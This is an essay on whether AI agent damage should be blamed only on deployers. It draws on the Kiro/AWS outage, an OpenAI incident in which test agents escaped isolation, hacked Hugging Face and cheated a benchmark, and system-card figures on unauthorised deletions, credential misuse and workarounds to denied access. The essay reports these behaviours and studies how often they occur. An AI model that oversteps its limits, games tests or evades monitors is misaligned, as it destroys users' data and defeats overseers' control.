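# Does Blaming Only the Deployer Hide Defects That Developers Should Fix?

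## What does it mean to say that whoever set the permissions is at fault?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or call other services. Companies now use agents to build and repair their own software, and some agents have deleted things that people needed. A common explanation afterwards is that somebody gave the agent too much access. Amazon gave this explanation for a December 2025 interruption at its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

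### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, stopped working for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings a service runs on. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without a human stepping in, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

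Amazon published a rebuttal the next day that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The problem was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of access rights that a person or program takes on. The company added that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had inquired about it, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

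The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both say that Kiro was in use, an engineer had too much access, and a service failed. Their dispute over a second event is partly about what counts as AWS, since a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the central detail, the reported deletion. The evidence for the deletion therefore comes from unnamed employees, though Amazon had an obvious chance to deny it in the post it wrote to correct the newspaper.

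Amazon also cited Kiro's defaults, telling CRN for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". But the default mode is Autopilot, in which, according to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the agent can change files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". Kiro's *Privacy and security* partly reconciles these statements. It says that commands the tool does not recognise need the user's approval in every mode, while commands on the user's trusted list follow their own policy. These pages may have changed since December, but "any action" still looks too strong. This matters because Amazon, as the maker of the tool, chose the defaults and the engineer did not.

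Kiro is built around models that other companies train, and Amazon did not say which one it was running. It was very probably a version of Claude, which the AI company Anthropic trains. Kiro's *Model selection*, in a version dated 13 December 2025, listed four models, all of them versions of Claude. The default setting, Auto, picked a model for each task from a pool that the page called "Claude Sonnet 4 and alike". OpenAI's models arrived only with GPT-5.6, according to a later version of the page. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), summarising a Business Insider report, also says that Kiro runs on Claude models with Amazon's own tooling. The exact version is unknown, and Amazon's engineers may have had choices that customers did not, so anyone who wanted to check whether the same model does this sort of thing elsewhere would not know which one to test.

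### The March statement

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document for the review meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the phrase was removed before the meeting.

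Amazon again published a correction, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that "the cause was unrelated to AI" in that case. In the same statement, Amazon said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It put part of the blame on its own systems, which had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

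These two sentences are hard to reconcile. The engineer would presumably not have made that error with correct advice, so the advice contributed to the outage. In defence of Amazon's wording, an outdated wiki could have misled a new employee just as well, and none of the incidents involved AI-written code. But this shows only that other things also went wrong, which is less than Amazon claimed.

Amazon uses Kiro, but it also builds the tool and sells it by monthly subscription. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use among employees. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo, from a few weeks before the outage, in which Amazon told engineers that it did not plan to support additional AI development tools from outside the company. When Amazon blamed the outage on "user error,"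 it accepted fault as a customer would, since the user was one of its own engineers, but it also cleared a product it was selling.

Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs and a regular critic of the company, could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct coverage of a routine outage. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn thought Amazon was spending more energy on the reputation of AI than on that of its engineers. The role may well have been misconfigured exactly as the February statement described, but the company had a commercial interest in finding the tool blameless.

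### Who can change what

Amazon's double part hides a chain that more often runs through several separate companies.

The *developer* is the company that trains the model, which for Kiro in December 2025 almost certainly means Anthropic. It can change whether the model tends to stop, ask, or take a destructive shortcut when something blocks its way, and that change reaches every customer who adopts the new version. The developer cannot set the access rights inside a customer's systems and usually does not know what they are.

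The next party is the *tool maker*, which builds the product through which the model acts. It writes the standing instructions sent to the model with each request, decides which commands need a human's approval, and can prevent users from switching off some protections. For example, in Claude Code, a coding agent for which Anthropic is both developer and tool maker, no rule that a user writes can approve the removal of certain critical folders in advance.

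The *infrastructure provider* runs the servers and databases on which the agent works. It decides how finely customers can divide access rights, whether a deletion takes effect at once, and what customers can recover afterwards. Recovery can matter a great deal. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code erased the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live database, which held years of course data, and that he got the data back with help from AWS support.

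The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it can access. Deployers choose the tool and often the model, and they can narrow access, require a second person's approval and keep backups. Amazon's own Kiro team later gave an example of narrowed access in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), which describes an agent that investigates alarms at night with read-only access to the company's AWS accounts. Almost 97 percent of its actions are reads. The agent can still reach a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot delete anything in those accounts.

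Incident records do not always distinguish between these parties. The *Kiro* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists AWS as both developer and deployer for the December outage and does not list Anthropic as a related entity. Anyone searching the database for incidents under Anthropic, which trained the model, would miss this one. In its January 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's government calls on organisations to clarify in advance how they divide risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers, according to the law firm CMS in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

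### Access and behaviour

*Permissions* are the technical limits on what an agent can read, change or delete. They can be quite specific. For instance, a sample rule in Kiro's documentation stops the agent from reading anything in a folder named "secrets".

Suppose a small bookshop keeps its orders in a live database and has a copy for testing. The owner asks an agent to clear old orders out of the test copy. Under the security rule of *least privilege*, a person or program gets only the access its task needs, which here means the right to read and delete in the test copy. But the owner, in a hurry, pastes in a password that opens both databases. This is a *configuration error*, meaning that the deployer chose a setting that allows more than they intended. When the agent cannot clear a table in the test copy, it tries the password on the live database and deletes the orders there.

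The agent could not have done this without the password. But the owner didn't ask for it, and an agent with the same password would have done no harm if it had stopped at the problem table and reported it. If the model takes such shortcuts in many shops, under many owners, the tendency comes from its training and is a *model-level defect*. The model may have no defect if it went wrong once because the owner had swapped the names of the two databases. A single incident seldom shows which explanation is right, so someone has to compare models under equal permissions.

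Grigorev's case seems closer to the one with the swapped names. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

Amazon's strongest defence is that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is right about access, since anyone who holds the bookshop's password can delete the orders. But it doesn't address how likely each holder is to do so, and it would remain true even if the agent made the deletion a hundred times more likely. An ordinary script deletes a live database only if somebody wrote that deletion into it or pointed it at the wrong target, and most engineers would hesitate before tearing down a service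 that customers were using.

The model's behaviour can matter even when the owner fully follows least privilege. An agent that has to remove duplicate orders from the live database needs permission to delete live orders, and it could still delete the wrong ones.

### Three questions inside "whose fault?"

People who ask whose fault an incident was may want to know what caused the damage, who should pay for it, or who should now change something. Disputes like the one between Amazon and the Financial Times make little progress partly because people use "fault" for all three.

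The bookshop's loss of its orders had at least two causes, the password's wide access and the agent's decision to use it. The orders would have survived if either had been absent, so showing that the password was a cause doesn't make the agent's decision any less of one. If the Financial Times' account is right, the December outage also required both the misconfigured role and the agent's choice to delete. The phrase "User error, not AI" presents two explanations as alternatives when both can be true.

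Who pays for a loss depends on contracts, the law, and who can best bear or insure it. Someone who didn't cause the loss can still have to pay, as employers routinely do for their employees' mistakes. The December outage hardly raised the question of who should pay, because Amazon would have been both claimant and defendant in any claim against the tool maker.

The question of who should make changes is about preventing future failures, and the answer can include a party that did nothing wrong and owes nothing. Amazon, for example, attributed the outage to a user's error but still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. After the March incident, it updated its internal guidance. Both measures are sensible, and both are changes to how the deployer works. Amazon didn't mention in either statement that it had changed how Kiro handles deletions or reported the model's behavior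 to Anthropic, though it may have done both in private.

*Deployer-only blame* is the view that all fault for an agent's damage lies with whoever set its permissions. It holds that the permissions caused the damage and the model's behaviour was only the occasion for it, that the deployer should bear the whole loss, and that only the deployer has anything to change. People often mistake a much weaker claim for this view. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget, "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review." Someone can agree with this and still think that the model should not have deleted a working environment. Amazon's "not AI" explanation rules out that criticism of the model.

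One part of the view can also be true without the others. A contract might make the bookshop bear its entire loss even though the developer is best placed to prevent the same shortcut in the next thousand shops. Or a court might make the developer pay even though the cheapest fix was a second password. "Only the deployer needs to change" follows from "the deployer could have prevented this" only if nobody else could have made the damage less likely at a reasonable cost. Whether that is true depends on how other models behave with the same access and what it would take to train this one to stop and ask, neither of which can be learned from an access log.

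## Why do many people hold the deployer responsible?

When an agent does damage, the deployer can usually act fastest. The bookshop's owner can change the password in a minute. The developer would have to notice a pattern across many customers, retrain the model, test the new version and wait for people to adopt it. The owner also knows what the developer doesn't, such as which database is live, which records have no backup, and whether the shop could survive losing a day's orders.

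Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, argues to security leaders and executives that the deployer is responsible. Programmers give ordinary software both a goal and a method, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the method itself. Trent disagrees with some people's conclusion that nobody controls the method any more, because the deployer still chooses the tools, the data, the identity under which the agent acts, and whether a person must approve irreversible steps. The wording of the goal matters too. Trent considers "Clean up the environment" a bad instruction and says a good one would name the test data, put backups off limits, and tell the agent to stop and ask before deleting more than a set number of rows. Deployers who don't specify what the agent should do when it cannot reach its goal safely have, in Trent's words, "defined the method by omission".

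This is sound advice, and the bookshop's owner followed little of it. But nothing on the owner's screen shows that this model tends to try other passwords when something blocks it, while the developer may know that from its own tests or from other customers. Training the model to stop when it is stuck would also spare every owner from having to write that instruction. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares a flaw in a model to what reliability engineers call a common-mode failure, in which all copies of a part share the same defect. The deployer can act faster, which is a good reason for it to act first, but changing one shop's password does not fix the defect for the other shops.

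### No model's error rate is zero

Suppose a developer does excellent work and its model takes a destructive shortcut in only one task out of 100,000. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day will still see one every ten days on average. A rough formula for the expected loss is

expected loss = N × p × L

where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that the agent does something destructive in any one of them, and L is the damage when it does. The deployer can shrink L with narrow permissions and good backups. It cannot verify p, and L may be the whole business, so a prudent deployer limits L whatever the developer promises.

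Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* takes this view of a mid-2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 records. The column attributes the root cause to permissioning rather than any "failure of intelligence", but it also mentions that the agent had explicit instructions to freeze all code and actions. Permissions don't explain why the agent failed to follow those instructions, even if tighter permissions would have made the failure harmless.

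Cutting p to a tenth reduces expected loss as much as cutting L to a tenth, and doing both reduces it to a hundredth. The need for limits "whatever the developer does" therefore doesn't excuse the developer. People also misconfigure limits, as the bookshop's owner did, and a capable enough model may get past limits that its operators had tested and trusted, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

### Somebody has to answer for it

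An AI agent can't pay damages, lose its job or explain itself to a regulator. An article on AIhub traces some of the confusion about whether agents can be responsible to the word "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without moment-to-moment direction. The philosopher Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" to mean the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, which makes them responsible for what they do. An agent has autonomy only in the engineers' sense, so the responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation.

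Most of the experts whom MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG surveyed in September 2026 seem to accept this. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 29 of them responded to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Seventy-two percent agreed, 17 percent disagreed and 10 percent were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the failure that worried the majority: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as decision makers might be fine when the stakes were low.

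The panel was asked whether an agent can own a decision, not whether responsibility lies with the company that trains a model or the company that deploys it, and there are people at both. The article that accompanied the results recommended naming "a human accountable for every decision", which seems to support blaming the deployer, but it also recommended governing the whole system, including "the developers who built it". SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because an organisation can name a responsible person far more easily than it can trace responsibility through several companies, and a court or a newspaper will look for the name first.

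Naming a person as responsible is also fair only if that person could have acted differently. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that it is problematic to blame a driver for not preventing an automated car's crash if people typically lack the reaction speed and attention to intervene in time. When the state condemns someone, the condemnation has to be true. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's commands every day, most of them harmless, is in much the same position as that driver, but an engineer who handed over an administrator's password could have withheld it.

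### "Rogue" agents and the Hugging Face incident

Some critics hold deployers responsible because they distrust the excuse that an agent "went rogue", which makes it seem that nobody at the company did anything. The best test of this argument is an incident in which one company was both the developer and the deployer.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its unreleased models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to isolate these AI agents from the internet and, in many cases, from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside a company system, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198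 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" (pursuing something other than what their developer intended). They see a conventional failure of safeguards and cite the sequence of events as evidence. On 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and took no action to shut it down. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test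 did not have to stop. On 5 July, another alarm revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began within the week. The last copy of the model was still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

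OpenAI concedes much of this. It had not extended its public products' safeguards to these tests, and it was not running the monitors of models' written reasoning that covered much of its other internal work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during such tests by more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that a model's surroundings matter, but weaker evidence for blaming deployers in general, because the tool maker supplies those instructions and software, and here the tool maker was OpenAI.

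The same investigation found faults in the training. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced the habit. Agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI has since expanded the training that rewards a model for asking or for stopping safely. Access explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to cheat. Some agents that came across the message board recognised the activity as hacking and would not join, though they had the same access to it as the agents that did. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the security expert Junade Ali attributes the escape to the agent's "indirect access to the internet", but adds that it escaped "in an attempt to cheat a benchmarking exercise".

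Nguyen and colleagues are right that "rogue" is a poor explanation and that people at OpenAI could have stopped the test at several points. Their warning about studying the model's behaviour seems too strong. OpenAI studied that behaviour and learned that its training had reinforced cheating. This finding counts against management, since people decided what the training would reward. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy institute's analysis, mentions media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach. If those reports are accurate, management's decisions include decisions about the model. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to present the causes as many and technical, so the outside investigations may change how much of the blame falls on management.

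The argument for holding deployers responsible does not support blaming them alone. Suppose a separate security firm had rented the model and run the same test with the same safeguards missing. The firm's managers would have ignored the same alarms and would deserve the same criticism. But OpenAI would still have made the decisions about training, and a rule that blamed only the firm would overlook them. The developer could then excuse itself by saying "the customer misconfigured it", just as a company that both develops and deploys a model can by saying "the agent went rogue". Nguyen and colleagues do not propose such a rule. They want investigators to begin with the conduct of the entities that "developed and deployed the system", which means companies in every role. Even Trent, who argues firmly for the deployer's responsibility, allows that developers can be defendants, and notes that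 California has already ruled out the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What experts say about developers

Experts who rated each party's responsibility separately put developers near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and read each other's reasons in between. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of party was for addressing 24 AI risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and people affected by AI received a moderate rating at most, although the experts judged them the most vulnerable. One participant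 compared AI with social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are "the best point of intervention".

The survey is less decisive for a deleted database than it seems. Its risks include weapons, unemployment and the concentration of power, and few of them resemble a bookshop's lost orders. A company that configures an agent also has more control than an ordinary user, so the low ratings for users may not apply to it. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly as having the specialised skills and resources to address a risk, which makes high ratings for developers more likely. But that definition suits the question of who should change something after an accident, though it helps little in deciding who should pay. They add that for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users "would come too late or operate at too small a scale".

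### The moral crumple zone

Even if the arguments for deployer responsibility mostly leave room for the developer's share, blame often stops at the person who used the machine. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one such pattern the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. People blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system, and the operator's reputation takes the damage that would otherwise fall on the system.

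SmarterArticles describes an interview study by Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee of 16 workers who regularly used AI that supports or makes decisions in healthcare, finance or management. In some jobs the system made the decision itself, such as whether to grant a loan, and the employee had to explain it to the customer. One worker in finance said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The sample was small and deliberately mixed, and the researchers did not interview the engineers or the managers who bought the systems. The study shows that some workers have to explain decisions they didn't make, but not how common this is.

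Singhal describes the reverse of Elish's pattern, in which people blame the model and this protects the people and institutions behind it. This is similar to the complaint about "rogue" agents. Whether the blame falls on the user, as in Elish's pattern, or on the model, the company that trained the model can escape blame.

Experiments on car crashes offer some evidence that people shift blame towards the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to read short invented accounts in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Each driver could be a human or a machine. Participants then rated, on a scale up to 100, how much the human was to blame and how much the human had caused the death. They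 gave the same ratings for the machine, represented by either the car or the company that designed it.

In some accounts, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, while being human instead of a machine raised it by only about two.

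The results changed when both drivers erred, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failing to step in. The machine's rating then depended on who else was driving:

| Study | Who was driving | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine as both drivers | 68.0 |
| 1 | Machine as main driver, human as second | 57.2 |
| 1 | Human as main driver, machine as second | 53.4 |
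| 2 | Machine alone | 75.6 |
| 2 | Machine as main driver, human as second | 59.5 |
| 2 | Human as main driver, machine as second | 48.5 |

In the first study, participants blamed the machine 11 to 15 points less when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine, even though it did the same thing in each role with either partner. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since the company behind a car with two machine drivers is responsible for two mistakes. But in the first and second studies, participants also blamed humans about 17 points more than machines when both had erred. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine because they expected less of it.

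The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap between human and machine was about 11 points in the fourth study and under 3 points in the fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants. People are not generally lenient toward machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. The leniency that Awad and colleagues found appears when a human who made a mistake is also involved.

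Something similar happened after a real crash in May 2016, when a Tesla drove into a truck with its Autopilot system on and the occupant died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the side of the truck against a bright sky. The press focused mostly on the driver and a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out that drivers of partially automated vehicles often have to take over at once when the automation fails, and that people have difficulty doing this. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Awad experiments, expects that the public and perhaps the courts "would tend to absolve technology" along with its manufacturers (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Semi-Autonomous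 Cars*).

An agent's deletion of a database often has the same structure as these double mistakes. Somebody granted too much access, as at Amazon, and the agent then did something it should not have. If people judge agents as they judge cars, they will take some blame off the agent and its developer when they hear about the password, even though the owner's carelessness didn't change how the agent behaved. The comparison is loose, because a deployer who chose the permissions weeks earlier had plenty of time to think, unlike a driver with a foot near the brake, and may deserve more blame. The experiments also don't establish how much blame a machine ought to get. They do suggest that when a human mistake seems to explain the whole accident, it may seem that way partly because a human was involved, and not because of anything the model did or didn't do.

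## Does the model matter when the permissions stay the same?

Amazon defended Kiro by saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. One way to test this is to give several models the same task and the same access, and count how often each does damage. If access explains the damage, the counts should be about equal. Anthropic and OpenAI have compared their own models in roughly this way, and outside researchers have compared models from several companies. In most of these tests, the counts differed widely.

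### Anthropic's destructive-action test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes one such test. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and known faults. Anthropic wrote this test after early versions of the model took reckless shortcuts inside the company. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation running on a server. The model did so in a way that also ended everyone else's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. It had enough access to do this, though nobody had asked it to.

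Each scenario in the test begins partway through a job that the model has to finish. The job is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and there is no person to ask. These conditions encourage the model to take a destructive step that nobody has authorised. A second model simulates the computer by inventing the result of each command, so nothing real can break.

The model under test can fail in two ways. It can be destructive, for instance by disrupting other users or services, or it can be "ineffective", meaning it gave up before properly looking for a safe way to do the job. Because giving up too early counts as a failure, a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

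*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card, gives total failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The models were tested in the same kind of scenario with the same simulated systems, so access can't explain the roughly thirtyfold gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. These totals overstate the damage. Anthropic divides Mythos Preview's 0.8 percent into 0.3 percent destructive and 0.5 percent ineffective, so most of its failures would have broken nothing. The older models' totals presumably include some ineffective failures too.

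Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times with the earlier incidents in mind, and the final version did better on the test than an early one. This suggests a developer can lower the rate without any customer changing a setting.

### Replaying real sessions

Anthropic also built a test from real sessions in which its staff were using Claude Code and the model, either Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview, did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing running jobs. It cut each session record off just before the destructive step and had both models choose the next action. Another model then judged whether that action was destructive.

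This comparison is close to ideal because both models had the same conversation and the same apparent access. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Opus 4.6 chose a destructive action in 40 to 48 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 18 to 25 percent, depending on which model's sessions Anthropic replayed. The newer model's rate was about half the older one's, a much smaller improvement than the tenfold one in the simulated test. Anthropic warns that the size of the difference depends heavily on which sessions are chosen.

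The replays also show how much a single incident depends on chance. At moments when a model had done something destructive, even Opus 4.6 did something else more often than not, so a single incident seldom shows whether a model has a defect.

Newer models have not always been more careful. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A deployer who upgrades without changing any permissions could face a higher risk of damage.

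### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a narrower test. While the model works on a task, the testers put a user's changes and data in its way, and it has to finish without overwriting them. A perfect score is 1. Of GPT-5.6's three sizes, Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
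|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The new flagship did slightly worse than its predecessor. The comparison may not be quite fair, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. The differences within the GPT-5.6 family are easier to interpret. Luna, the cheapest model, fell short of a perfect score by 0.27 and Sol by 0.17, so a company that switches to Luna to save money takes on more risk under the same permissions. The deployer or the tool maker usually chooses the model, so the developer isn't always solely responsible for it.

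### Faults that developers reported themselves

OpenAI also disclosed that Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. It found this by replaying its employees' coding sessions, with both models continuing from the same points. It attributed the behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that an action is allowed unless clearly forbidden. Instructions that stressed persistence could make it worse.

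In one of OpenAI's examples, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) says that users outside the company also reported deletions. One reported that an agent running Sol had wiped their home directory after working out its location wrongly.

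The virtual machines are a hard case for anyone who wants to blame only the deployer. The agent needed permission to delete virtual machines because that was its task, and the user had named the correct ones. A very careful deployer might have restricted the agent to those three machines, but that would mean writing a new access rule for every clean-up. It would be much easier for the model to stop and say so when it couldn't find a machine.

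Both companies have also described models looking for more access than they had. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had used credentials it had not been given. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. Leaving credentials where an agent can find them is a configuration error that the deployer should fix. But the user had not authorised Sol to find and move those credentials, so "too much access" describes only part of what went wrong.

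### Changing the model and the instructions separately

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a test that separates the model's contribution from that of its instructions. The models worked in realistic office software, including email, messaging and sales applications. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Each model did the tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

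| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Either change alone reduced destructive actions to zero in this test, so a deletion by Sol without the policy would have had two causes, like the bookshop's loss of its orders.

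The new model reduced the overall rate of misaligned outcomes, which include unauthorised payments and leaked data, more than the policy did. Astra without the policy had a lower rate than Sol with it. The policy still more than halved Sol's rate, and a tool maker can add it in an afternoon. OpenAI already gives it to users by default.

Another of OpenAI's tests resembles the bookshop example. The model runs into a barrier it should respect, such as a message denying it access. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped some of these attempts. Still, 19 percent is high enough that a deployer shouldn't rely on Astra to stop when it is denied access.

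### Comparisons by outsiders

In each of these tests, a company compared its own models. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models from different companies. It tests for "overeager" actions, in which an agent makes changes or reads sensitive information without authorisation from the request. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder that holds some junk, some project files and the only copy of a service's passwords. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that ordinary tests of coding ability would miss this, because they count the run as a success if the agent also did what the user asked.

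Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on four coding products, and three of the models they used worked in all four. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

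Within Claude Code, changing only the model could more than halve the rate of misbehaviour. In Gemini CLI, the three models were statistically indistinguishable. Changing the product made a bigger difference than changing the model. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, to 27.7 percent in Claude Code. It had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. A model's rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on the product, and someone who wants to know whether a defect is in the model has to test it in several products.

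People who rechecked a sample of 50 runs agreed with only about three quarters of the automatic flags, so the figures are somewhat too high. Nearly all runs used the same random setting of the scenario generator, but repeating one combination with two other settings gave similar results.

The wording of the request also mattered, which supports Trent's advice to deployers about writing good instructions. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9 to 15.8 percent when Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph that specified what the agent was allowed to touch. The effect was much weaker in the larger, more varied set, at least for the one model they checked there, so clear instructions may help less in practice than this result suggests.

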